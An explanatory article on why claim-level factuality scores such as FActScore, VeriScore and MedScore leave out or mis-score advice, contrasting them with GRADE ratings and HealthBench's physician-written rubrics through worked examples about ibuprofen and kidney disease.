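# Judging AI Advice and Recommendations That Factuality Scores Leave Out

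## What do factuality scores count, and what do they discard?

A claim-level factuality score measures how much of a language model's long answer is supported by evidence. The evaluator, usually a second language model, splits the answer into short claims, looks for evidence on each one, and counts those that are supported. Researchers adopted this procedure because long answers mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text gives a reader very little information.

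Factuality scores rely on the idea of a verifiable claim, which is a statement about an event or state of affairs that evidence could show to be true or false. "Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug" is a verifiable claim. "You should not take ibuprofen" is advice, a statement of what someone should do, given their situation and aims. Evidence bears on the advice, but so do the state of the person's kidneys, the other medicines they take and how much pain they will put up with. Several widely used scores deal with this difficulty by leaving advice out.

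That matters because people regularly ask AI models for advice. Anthropic sampled one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, narrowed them to roughly 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. It found about 38,000, or 6%. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* lists the main subjects as health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Anthropic's definition is narrow because it excludes general requests for information or opinions. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* uses a much wider category, "Asking", which covers 49% of messages. OpenAI reads this as a sign that people value the chatbot most as an advisor, but "Asking" also includes plain requests for information, so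 the real share of advice-seeking probably lies between the two figures.

### Split, retrieve, verify

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later scores follow. They split a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The sentence itself was too coarse a unit: a ChatGPT sentence of that period held 4.4 such facts on average, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Next they retrieved passages from a body of text that users have reason to trust, in this case Wikipedia. Finally a person or a language model decided whether the passages supported each fact. For an answer $y$ containing the set of atomic facts $A_y$, the score is

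$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and a system's overall score is the average of $f$ over the prompts it did not decline to answer. Paid annotators applied this by hand to biographies of 183 people, at about $4 a biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, every fact carries equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies because biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, and they warned that the score does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable material. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, repeats all three assumptions. Nobody had to discard advice at this stage,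 because biographies rarely tell readers what to do.

The scores still included some opinions. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI statements that annotators had marked as not supported and classed five of them (16.7%) as subjective. One was a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which the system had copied without attribution. Nothing in it was false in the ordinary sense, but the annotation scheme had no label for a relevant statement that evidence cannot settle, so it counted as an error.

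SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia, which extends claim checking to almost any topic. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE reused FActScore's extraction prompt, which was written for biographies, and added little more than a short task description. SAFE also rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone and removes claims irrelevant to the question, but neither step tests whether a claim could be true or false. The "facts" it extracted for checking included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV." On five texts, the relevance step deleted 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the deleted claims were relevant.

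### Why VeriScore leaves advice out

Extracting everything causes a problem at the verification stage. Evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it open. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, Song and colleagues found only nine that the results contradicted, so they merged the contradicted and open cases as "unsupported". Under that rule, a claim with no evidence either way lowers the score as much as a false one. A search on "try walking instead of taking a taxi" will turn up plenty of pages but nothing that makes the sentence true or false, so the answer loses marks even though the sentence isn't wrong. Song and colleagues considered this penalty unfair, and their metric, VeriScore, avoids it by extracting only verifiable claims.

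A few lines in the extraction prompt tell the model to exclude stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements and "suggestions, advice, instructions", and to reply "No verifiable claim" if a sentence contains nothing else. The model processes the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context so that it can replace pronouns with names. Each extracted claim becomes a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results.

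Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's extractor on 120 texts from eight sources. Three annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. The annotators were instructed to favour the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. The result therefore confirms that the filter works as intended, but does not show whether readers needed the sentences it removed.

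VeriScore also repairs a weakness in FActScore, which measures precision alone and so favours a system that writes very little. It borrows a combined measure from SAFE called F1@K. Let $C$ be the set of claims extracted from an answer $r$, and let $S(r)$ be the number of those claims that the evidence supports. Then

$$P(r)=\frac{S(r)}{|C|},\qquad R_K(r)=\min\left(\frac{S(r)}{K},\,1\right)$$

$$F_1@K(r)=\frac{2\,P(r)\,R_K(r)}{P(r)+R_K(r)}\ \text{ if } S(r)>0,\quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

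Precision $P$ is the share of claims that hold up. Recall $R_K$ compares the number of supported claims with a target, $K$, and a system's VeriScore is its average F1@K over a set of prompts. (The paper's printed formula for $S$ has a stray factor of $1/|C|$, which would make precision divide by $|C|$ twice. Its wording defines $S$ as a number of claims, as here.)

Song and colleagues set the target $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested systems' answers to the same kind of prompt. The target therefore depends on how many claims those systems make, rather than on anyone's view of what a good answer must contain. The table gives $K$ for each kind of text, next to the number of verifiable claims per sentence that the extractor found in GPT-4's responses.

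| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence | K |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books (FreshBooks) | 2.31 | 24 |
| Questions about objects and concepts (LongFact) | 2.24 | 32 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 |
| History questions (AskHistorians) | 1.90 | 21 |
| Explanations for lay readers (ELI5) | 1.71 | 21 |
| Short factual questions (FreshQA) | 1.00 | 4 |
| Users' own conversations with ChatGPT (ShareGPT) | 0.92 | 11 |
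| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.03 | 1 |

The figure for stories is near zero, as it should be. The ShareGPT row matters more because its prompts come from real users, and they yield less than half as many checkable claims per sentence as LongFact prompts. Advice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since people also ask chatbots for drafts, code and jokes. Even so, the score covers less of the test material as that material gets closer to everyday use.

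Dropping advice also removes only part of the unfairness that Song and colleagues set out to fix. Advice no longer lowers precision, but it adds nothing to recall, so an answer that spends its length on recommendations will fall short of $K$. An answer made up entirely of sound advice has $S=0$ and scores zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge the general bias towards longer, fact-heavy output, giving an example from FreshQA. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%) but scored lower because its answers were brief, with 3.4 claims per response against 5.5.

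### What the filter removes

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) made this filtering more systematic in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* by giving it a separate stage. Their extractor, Claimify, starts with a selection step in which a language model judges each sentence three times, and the sentence goes forward only if the model finds verifiable content at least twice. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable material, the model rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part. Without the selection step, Claimify's score for covering verifiable content and excluding the rest fell from 83.7 to 54.4 out of 100.

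Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how many sentences contain a factual claim. Three annotators reviewed 6,490 sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot, under guidelines which noted that a whole answer could consist of advice or speculation and so contain no factual claim. They found a factual claim in 63% of sentences. The other 37% included introductory lines and remarks about failed searches, so advice and judgement made up a smaller share. SAFE extracted nothing from only 6.5% of the unverifiable sentences, against 88.3% for Claimify and 97.9% for VeriScore. But VeriScore is so strict that it also extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that did contain a factual claim.

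Factuality scores discard several kinds of material, most obviously imperatives. Claimify rejected a travel tip to walk, cycle or take public transport on arrival because it advised a course of action and stated no fact. Conditional advice ("if the pain lasts more than six weeks, see a doctor") is dropped for the same reason, and VeriScore also excludes hypotheticals. Yet the condition is often the most valuable part of such advice, because readers need it to know whether the advice applies to them.

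Comparisons of options, such as the travel tip's comparison of walking with renting a car, are harder to classify. Evidence can show whether a fixed-rate mortgage costs more than a variable one this year, but whether it suits a particular borrower depends on how that borrower feels about risk. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), whose definition of a factual claim Metropolitansky and Larson adopt, distinguishes factual claims by their specificity. It counts "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because the claim can be checked against rankings. Rankings don't cover which university is best for a particular applicant.

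Factuality scores also leave out forecasts, even though nearly every decision depends on one. Claimify discarded a sentence on how regenerative medicine could change transplantation and lifespan, and it cut another sentence's warning that some threatened organisms may not survive much longer without conservation. An evaluator has to grade a forecast before the outcome is known, though it may become checkable later. The last kind of statement left out is the value judgement. Some value judgements are decoration ("mind blowing speeds"), but others are essential to an argument, such as the view in the annotation guidelines that technological progress should be inclusive.

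These kinds of content usually share a sentence with facts. Ni and colleagues define an opinion as a judgement based on facts, and their example is a governor who speaks of "needed projects" such as widening a highway to six lanes. The project is a fact and the need for it is an opinion. Similarly, the advice "avoid ibuprofen, because it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys" combines an instruction with a factual reason. A good extractor keeps the reason and drops the instruction. An evaluator could instead turn the instruction into a claim about what the evidence or expert guidance recommends, as the metric MedScore does for medical answers.

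Deciding what to count and what to discard takes judgement. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators began with an agreement of 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and reached 0.72 only after two practice rounds and discussion. List items, which chatbots often use to give advice, are particularly hard to classify. "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation or a description of something a company has done, and the line that would settle it can be too far up the page to be included in the text the model is given.

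Factuality scores also miss omissions, because an omission gives the extractor no claim to extract. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England whose stated facts are accurate but which never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore gives such a text a high score. F1@K also misses the omission, because its recall term counts the supported claims in an answer without a list of the claims the answer needed. A rubric that an expert writes before grading can supply that list.

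### Are judgements too subjective to label?

One defence of the filter is that evaluators could never label opinions and recommendations consistently, so including them would only add noise. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a benchmark of 800 claims, taken from peer reviews of machine-learning papers at two conferences. It follows the usual practice by including a "verifiable-only" slice of 131 claims, which leaves out any "opinion, recommendation, or forward-looking judgment". But it also labels the full set, in which a language model tagged 444 claims as objective and 356 as subjective.

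Two language models independently assigned each of the 800 claims one of four labels, from "supported" to "not determined", and a person decided the cases where the labels differed. They differed on 38.2% of the subjective claims and 41.4% of the objective ones. On 300 claims that people labelled, the automated labels matched the human consensus for 90.1% of subjective claims and 90.5% of objective ones.

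This counts against the idea that judgements can't be labelled reliably, though less strongly than the figures suggest. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues think that vague claims give two labellers less to disagree about, since both tend to settle on "partially supported" or "not determined". For the comparison of disagreement rates, the models also worked from the paper authors' replies to the reviewer and did not consult the manuscript. They were therefore largely agreeing on whether the authors had conceded the point, which doesn't show that a recommendation was good.

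### Two answers about back pain

To see how the scoring arithmetic affects advice, suppose a person with chronic kidney disease asks a chatbot what to take for back pain. Doctors generally advise such patients against taking ibuprofen because it can damage their kidneys further.

Answer A recommends ibuprofen and makes eight true claims about it, including its drug class, how it blocks prostaglandin production, that it also lowers fever, the usual tablet strength, and how long a dose lasts. Answer B makes three true claims: ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory, drugs of this class can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and they can make chronic kidney disease worse. It then advises against ibuprofen, suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about paracetamol, and says to seek urgent care for numbness around the groin or loss of bladder control.

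Suppose that $K$ is 8. VeriScore's extractor drops the recommendation from A and all three pieces of advice from B. Both answers have a precision of 1, since every remaining claim is true. A's recall is 8/8, so its F1@K is 1.0. B's recall is 3/8, or 0.375, which gives

$$F_1@8 = \frac{2\times 1\times 0.375}{1+0.375}\approx 0.55.$$

The dangerous answer, A, scores nearly twice as high as the safe one, B. Going back to the older practice of extracting everything would not help B. If the search supports none of the recommendations, A's precision is 8 out of 9, or 0.89, and B's is 3 out of 6, or 0.50, so B is penalized for giving more advice. If precision counts only verifiable claims, both answers score 1.0.

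No other value of $K$ puts B ahead either. The two answers tie when the target is three claims or fewer, and A wins when it is higher. Only B includes the fact that matters most to this patient, that the drug can worsen kidney disease, but that fact counts the same as the tablet strength in A. B would need five more true claims to tie with A at $K=8$, and because VeriScore doesn't test relevance, these could be five facts about the history of ibuprofen.

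## Can advice be rewritten as claims and checked?

Instead of discarding advice, an evaluator can try to rewrite it as a claim that can be checked. For example, "Don't take ibuprofen" becomes "People with kidney disease should not take ibuprofen," and the evaluator looks for evidence on that claim. This works for only part of a recommendation, because the rest depends on the person's circumstances and wishes, which aren't in the medical literature.

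### The parts of a recommendation

In the back-pain example, the safe answer advised a person with chronic kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen and ask about paracetamol. That advice depends mainly on two claims, that ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys and that paracetamol is usually safer for them. Medical research can show whether these claims are true.

The advice also assumes facts about the person, for instance that they have kidney disease and no liver condition that makes paracetamol risky. An evaluator has to find these facts in the question or in the patient's records, and people who ask a chatbot often leave them out of their questions.

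Advice also serves an aim, which here is to reduce the pain without further damaging the kidneys. Someone in the last weeks of a terminal illness might care far more about relieving the pain than protecting their kidneys, and the same facts would then support different advice.

Finally, someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm. Suppose that a drug prevents two strokes and causes one serious bleed for every 100 people who take it for five years. Let $w$ be how bad a patient considers a bleed compared with a stroke, so that $w=1$ means equally bad. Counted in strokes, the net benefit per 100 people is

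$$2-w$$

and the drug is worth taking if $w$ is below 2. A trial can estimate the number of strokes and bleeds. A survey could even estimate the average $w$, but this patient's $w$ may be different, and a well-informed patient with a $w$ of 3 makes no mistake in refusing the drug.

### How GRADE separates evidence from advice

Medicine already has a formal way to rate the evidence separately from the balance of benefits and harms. Many panels that write clinical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which gives each recommendation two ratings. The World Health Organization's guideline *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults* defines both. Certainty of evidence, rated high, moderate, low or very low, is the panel's confidence that the estimates of a treatment's effects are good enough to support a decision. Strength of recommendation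 is the panel's confidence that the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones. A strong recommendation means that the panel is confident they do, and a weak or "conditional" one means that they probably do.

The two ratings often differ. According to the Brazilian Society of Anesthesiology's *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a panel may make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, for example when the benefit is clear and the risk minimal, or when no safe alternative exists. It may also make a weak recommendation despite good evidence. In the stroke example, a large trial could measure both effects precisely, but a panel might make only a conditional recommendation because patients differ widely in how bad they consider a bleed.

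According to the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*, all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so clinicians should take the time to help each patient choose according to their own values.

An evaluator can verify that a guideline recommends X, but this may not settle whether a given person should do X. A strong recommendation mostly settles the question, but if the recommendation is conditional, a good answer has to present X as a choice. An evaluator could check for this by including the recommendation's strength in the rewritten claim. If a chatbot told a user they must take a drug that the guideline recommends only conditionally, that would then count as a false claim about the guideline.

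### How MedScore rewrites advice

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), a factuality metric for long medical answers, is the most direct attempt to check advice as claims. Earlier claim extractors suit the plain statements of a biography, but medical answers are full of suggestions, commands and sentences that begin with "if".

They first listed the ways an extracted claim can go wrong. The table gives six of these faults and how many claims had each one when people checked three answers by hand. A claim can have more than one fault.

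| Fault | What goes wrong | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim narrates the conversation or offers sympathy | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | It distorts the original sentence or adds to it | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete | It loses a condition or qualifier | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrongly structured | It is a command, or sits inside a phrase such as "they said" | 7 | 0 | 0 |
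| Context-dependent | It refers to something it doesn't name | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | It repeats another claim with small changes | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| No fault (valid) | | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| All claims | | 75 | 39 | 10 |

A seventh fault, omission, covers content in the medical answer that the extractor should have turned into a claim but didn't. It doesn't cover anything the answer itself left out.

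MedScore extracts claims with GPT-4o-mini, which receives one sentence at a time with its context. The prompt describes each fault and how to avoid it, then gives eight worked examples that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected. The two instructions that matter most for advice are to turn commands into declarative statements and to keep any condition attached to the statement it limits. Commands need rewriting because medical reference works contain few sentences like "Take ibuprofen for your pain" to compare them with.

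Consider the sentence "If you have kidney disease, don't take ibuprofen for your back; ask a pharmacist about paracetamol." An extractor that splits as finely as FActScore's might produce three claims:

- You have kidney disease.
- You should not take ibuprofen.
- You should ask a pharmacist about paracetamol.

The first has turned a condition into an assertion. This does happen: from a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon", FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare." The other two claims have lost the condition altogether, so a verifier would have to decide whether people in general should avoid ibuprofen. VeriScore would drop the sentence as advice. A rewriting in MedScore's manner would give something like this:

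- People with kidney disease should avoid taking ibuprofen for back pain.
- People with kidney disease who have back pain can ask a pharmacist about paracetamol as an alternative to ibuprofen.

An evaluator can compare both statements with a guideline or textbook. But the rewriting has replaced "you" with a group of people, so the comparison tests whether the advice suits that group, not whether the reader belongs to it.

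### How much advice does the rewriting recover?

Huang and colleagues tested MedScore on 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public. To make the answers read like a chatbot's, they had the language model Llama 3.1 405B add explanations and sympathetic remarks to each doctor's reply without changing the recommendations. They named the result AskDocsAI.

FActScore's method extracted an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers (14.67%), while the other two extracted at least one from every answer. Huang and colleagues counted an empty result as a failure because they assumed that each answer, having come from a doctor's reply, must contain at least one checkable piece of medical information. That standard is a little too strict for VeriScore, which is designed to exclude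 advice, but the results show how much of an ordinary medical reply that design ignores.

Another test used PUMA, a collection of about 10,000 answers that members of the public wrote on Yahoo! Answers. VeriScore found no claims in 53.69% of these and MedScore found none in 10.09%. The answers are shorter and worse, with one beginning "LOL cute question", so some of them probably contain no claims.

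The hand check matters because the number of claims doesn't show their quality. Only 18.7% of FActScore's claims were valid, against 71.8% for MedScore and 90% for VeriScore. But VeriScore extracted very few claims. From the same three answers, MedScore produced 28 valid claims, FActScore 14 and VeriScore 9. MedScore therefore recovered about three times as much usable material as VeriScore, but it also produced 11 invalid claims to VeriScore's one. Four of the invalid claims had lost a condition or qualifier, the fault that does the most damage to advice.

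Three answers are a very small sample, and the annotators judged the claims by the same list of faults that is in MedScore's prompt. The direction of the result is plausible, but the percentages could easily change with more answers.

Huang and colleagues also ran MedScore's output through Core, a filter that removes duplicate and unfaithful claims. Core cut the 39 claims to 26, but it removed nine of the 28 valid claims, so the valid share rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%.

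### Why the same answers score 63% or 95%

Once the extractor has produced its claims, a verifier marks each one true or false, and an answer's score is the share marked true. On AskDocsAI, Huang and colleagues obtained average MedScore results from 63% to 95% for the same answers, depending on which model did the verifying and what it compared the claims with. They tried three sources:

- **The verifier's own knowledge.** GPT-4o or a specialised medical model judged each claim without any documents. A claim passes if the model believes it.
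- **The original doctor's reply.** Another model, Mistral Small, decided whether the reply supported the claim. Llama had added explanations that the doctor never wrote, so a correct definition of a medical term could fail.
- **Medical literature.** A search tool retrieved the five most relevant passages from research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work. A correct claim could fail because those five passages didn't cover it. (The researchers removed Wikipedia from the collection after searches brought up the plots of medical films and television shows.)

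MedScore scores advice, which VeriScore leaves out, but it also brings back the penalty for unsettled claims that Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to avoid. It has no category for claims that the evidence leaves open, and it counts an unclear reply from the verifier as "false".

The scores varied by 32 percentage points even though the answers didn't change, so a score of 80% on its own is weak evidence of how good the advice is. Comparing two chatbots makes sense only if the evaluator uses the same verifier and source for both. Even then, AskDocsAI can't be used to test whether MedScore gives harmful advice a lower score than sound advice, because doctors wrote all of its recommendations and nobody added bad ones.

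Of the three sources, only the doctor's reply is about the particular patient, so it could show that a recommendation is wrong for that patient even if it is fine for most people. But most chatbot users have not had a doctor answer their question.

### True in general, wrong for the patient

"Most surgeons recommend removing the gallbladder when gallstones cause repeated attacks of pain" is true, and a verifier will find plenty of support for it. The operation may still be a bad idea for a frail 88-year-old with severe heart failure. If the evaluator checks only what surgeons usually recommend, a chatbot that recommends surgery to that person gets full marks. Conversely, an unusual recommendation may suit an unusual patient but fail the check because no guideline makes it.

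The two back-pain answers show how much the score depends on the wording of the rewritten claims. Suppose the evaluator rewrites all the advice and finds support for the three new claims from B, the safe answer. With its three facts, B then has six supported claims out of six and scores 1.0.

A's recommendation could become "People with back pain can take ibuprofen". That is generally true, so together with its eight facts, A scores 9 out of 9 and ties with B. If the recommendation instead becomes "People with chronic kidney disease can take ibuprofen for back pain", the verifier should reject it, and A scores 8 out of 9, or 0.89. This puts B ahead, which improves on VeriScore, where A won easily. But B leads by only 0.11 because every claim still counts equally.

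Even getting that far requires the evaluator to take the kidney disease from the question, since A never mentions it. MedScore's instructions focus on conditions stated in the answer. Under its list of faults, a claim is "hallucinated" if it adds information absent from the original sentence, so an extractor that follows the instructions may well produce the harmless general version.

Other evaluators deliberately remove patient details from advice before checking it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a claim-extraction prompt that turns instructions about one patient into general claims, which are easier to look up. One of the prompt's examples is an instruction to keep an 80-year-old "NPO" (nothing by mouth). However, the paper's list of medical errors includes the missed contraindication, where a model recommends a treatment that is unsafe for the particular patient,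 such as isotretinoin during pregnancy. Isotretinoin causes serious birth defects, but the general claim that it is an effective treatment for severe acne is true and will pass.

### Checking claims with the patient kept in

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by judging each statement twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in question. The benchmark contains 276 language-model answers, about half to short consumer questions ("Can I take Nyquil and Benadryl at the same time?") and half to exam-style cases with long patient descriptions. Each entry includes a summary of the relevant facts from the question, such as the patient's age, history and medications, so that annotators can apply them to every statement in the answer.

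They also changed the unit of checking. Physicians had earlier marked 5,755 small claims from these answers as true or false. Iqbal and colleagues' annotators regrouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets", each containing the clauses a reader needs to judge it. According to one answer, doctors generally reserve clozapine, an antipsychotic, for patients whom at least two other drugs have failed. The original splitting had spread this condition over three claims, which the annotators rejoined.

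The general and patient-specific verdicts differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. The published error rates were 13.6% for snippets judged as general statements and 10.5% for snippets judged for the patient. If every snippet has both labels, roughly 100 of the 124 must have been wrong in general but right for the patient, and only about two dozen right in general but wrong for the patient. A statement like "The next step is to start clozapine" could belong to the larger group, because it is bad advice for most people with schizophrenia but good advice for someone who has already tried two other drugs.

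So in this benchmark, checking only for general truth would penalise well-fitted statements more often than it would accept ill-fitted ones. Ill-fitted statements are still the greater worry because they can lead to harm. The 4.9% may understate the problem for advice, since many snippets are background facts that hold for everyone.

Judging statements for a particular patient is also harder than judging them in general. Six annotators labelled the same 64 snippets, and their agreement on Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.662 for general correctness but 0.472 for correctness in the patient's case. The annotators had backgrounds in biomedical language processing and could see physicians' verdicts on the smaller claims, so clinicians without those verdicts might agree more or less.

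Advice is hard to check partly because details are missing. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, found that annotators kept disagreeing about claims from patients' social media posts, even with added context. One patient wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some annotators took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others skipping periods, and the two readings call for different evidence. Chatbots usually write more precisely than this, but the people who ask them for advice often don't. An evaluator who has to guess what the user meant can't be certain whether the advice fits.

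Iqbal and colleagues then tested whether keeping linked clauses together helps a language model find errors. They used an F1 score for false statements, which combines the share of flagged statements that are false with the share of false statements that the model flags. For statements linked by a cause or condition, GPT-5.4 scored 0.304 on the small claims and 0.387 on the snippets. About a quarter of that gain came from clearer wording, and the rest came from keeping the clauses together. This supports MedScore's rule of keeping the condition with the advice. But when the older GPT-4o did the checking and could see the whole question and answer, it scored higher on the small claims for these linked statements.

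The scores are low in absolute terms. Without any documents to consult, the best score across all snippets was 0.431. A checker would get that score if it caught 43% of the false statements and 43% of the statements it flagged were false. Searching the web and PubMed, a database of biomedical research, barely changed the result on a held-out test set (0.497 against 0.491). Letting the checker skip its least confident cases raised the score to 0.552, but it then judged only 61% of the snippets. Grouping tended to help stronger models more, so models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

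A better verifier still wouldn't help with omissions. Answer B gets credit when its advice is rewritten as claims, because it warns about numbness and loss of bladder control, which can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. Answer A has no such warning, so there is no sentence to rewrite and its score doesn't drop.

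## How does HealthBench turn physicians' judgement into a score?

A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for a question, each worth positive or negative points. A grader (a person or a language model) decides whether the answer meets each one. Because the criteria cover what a good answer should contain, a rubric can penalise answer A for leaving out the urgent warning signs.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this method to health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

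### From a conversation to a list of criteria

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, who is either a member of the public or a health worker, and the model under test writes the next reply. The conversations are realistic but not records of real consultations. OpenAI generated some artificially, took others from exercises in which people tried to make models fail, and favoured difficult ones. A HealthBench score therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot gives good advice in ordinary use.

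Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and attached points to them. A criterion with positive points describes something the reply should do, and one with negative points describes a fault. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, explains that a language model receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It repeats this for every criterion, so one reply may need 10 to 20 calls. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the reply contains the fault. OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

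MedScore has to find evidence that a recommendation is correct, which is the main difficulty with checking advice. A HealthBench grader only has to check whether the reply makes a recommendation that a physician has already judged to be right for this user. This is much easier, but it makes the score depend on the physician's opinion, and physicians don't always agree.

The points also set trade-offs that the user might make differently. In the earlier example of a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeds, the patient decided how bad a bleed was compared with a stroke. A rubric sets such comparisons in advance, for everyone who asks the question.

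### Scoring one answer

Let $p_{ij}$ be the points for criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, and let $M_i$ be the set of criteria that the reply meets. The score for that reply is the points it earns divided by the positive points available:

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in M_i}p_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,p_{ij}>0}p_{ij}}$$

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. The rubric is illustrative and uses labels, such as "safety" and "diabetes", that are not among HealthBench's actual categories.

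The table gives the six criteria and the points for two replies. The good reply covers everything. The flawed one ignores her fear of needles and invents clinical information, such as a blood test result she never mentioned.

| Criterion | Points if met | Good reply | Flawed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
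| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 22 | | 22 | 8 |

The good reply scores 1.0. The flawed one scores

$$\frac{5+7+4-8}{22}=\frac{8}{22}\approx 0.36.$$

By itself, ignoring the needles would have reduced the score to 16/22, or 0.73, but it would not have lowered a claim-level factuality score.

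A reply that met none of the positive criteria and committed both faults would score −10/22, or −0.45. HealthBench allows negative scores for single replies and clips only the average over all the conversations to between 0 and 1, so a very bad reply can cancel out some of the credit for a good one. For example, a perfect reply and a reply scoring −0.45 average 0.27, but they would average 0.5 if HealthBench first raised the negative score to zero.

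Because the formula divides by the total positive points, the same fault lowers the score more when the rubric has fewer positive points, even though the fault is no more dangerous. Fabrication takes 0.36 off the insulin score, but it would take off only 0.16 if the positive criteria added up to 50 points.

Under VeriScore, back-pain answer A had a perfect score and answer B had 0.55, but scoring them with a rubric can reverse that ranking. Suppose a physician awards 8 points for advising against ibuprofen, 5 for suggesting a conversation about paracetamol and 7 for the urgent warning signs, and deducts 10 for recommending ibuprofen. Answer B scores 20 out of 20. Answer A scores −10/20, or −0.5, because it recommends ibuprofen and no criterion covers its eight true facts.

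A rubric can still miss faults that its writer didn't foresee. If A had recommended naproxen, which is in the same class and carries the same kidney risk, a grader applying the criterion literally would not deduct the 10 points. A more general criterion ("recommends any anti-inflammatory drug of this class") would catch it, so the score depends a good deal on how carefully physicians word the criteria.

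### What the criteria reward

Each HealthBench criterion belongs to one of five categories, which OpenAI calls axes. Inspect Evals gives the share of criteria in each.

| Axis | Share of criteria | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | Whether the reply is thorough enough |
| Accuracy | 33% | Whether the information is medically correct and based on evidence |
| Context awareness | 16% | Whether the reply responds to the situation and asks for missing details |
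| Communication quality | 8% | Whether the presentation is clear and the vocabulary suitable |
| Instruction following | 4% | Whether the reply does what the user asked while keeping them safe |

Accuracy, the axis closest to what a claim-level factuality score measures, accounts for only a third of the criteria. Completeness, the largest axis, concerns what a response leaves out. These shares are based on the number of criteria rather than their points, so they only roughly indicate how much each axis contributes to the final score.

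Claim checkers can't account for the personal details that users leave out of their questions. A rubric can reward context awareness by giving points for asking about those details. In 594 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, the model should ask for missing information. Another 1,071 concern uncertainty, such as ambiguous symptoms, and 482 concern emergencies in which the user needs to be sent for care.

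### The full, hard and consensus sets

OpenAI publishes three versions of the test, and a model's scores on them can differ greatly. The full set has all 5,000 conversations. The hard set has 1,000 that models did badly on. The consensus set has 3,671 conversations but grades only 34 important behaviours, using criteria that at least two physicians validated for each conversation.

The table gives the scores that OpenAI reported in 2025 for two of its models.

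| Set | Conversations | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,000 | 32.0% | 59.8% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Consensus | 3,671 | 88.7% | 92.8% |

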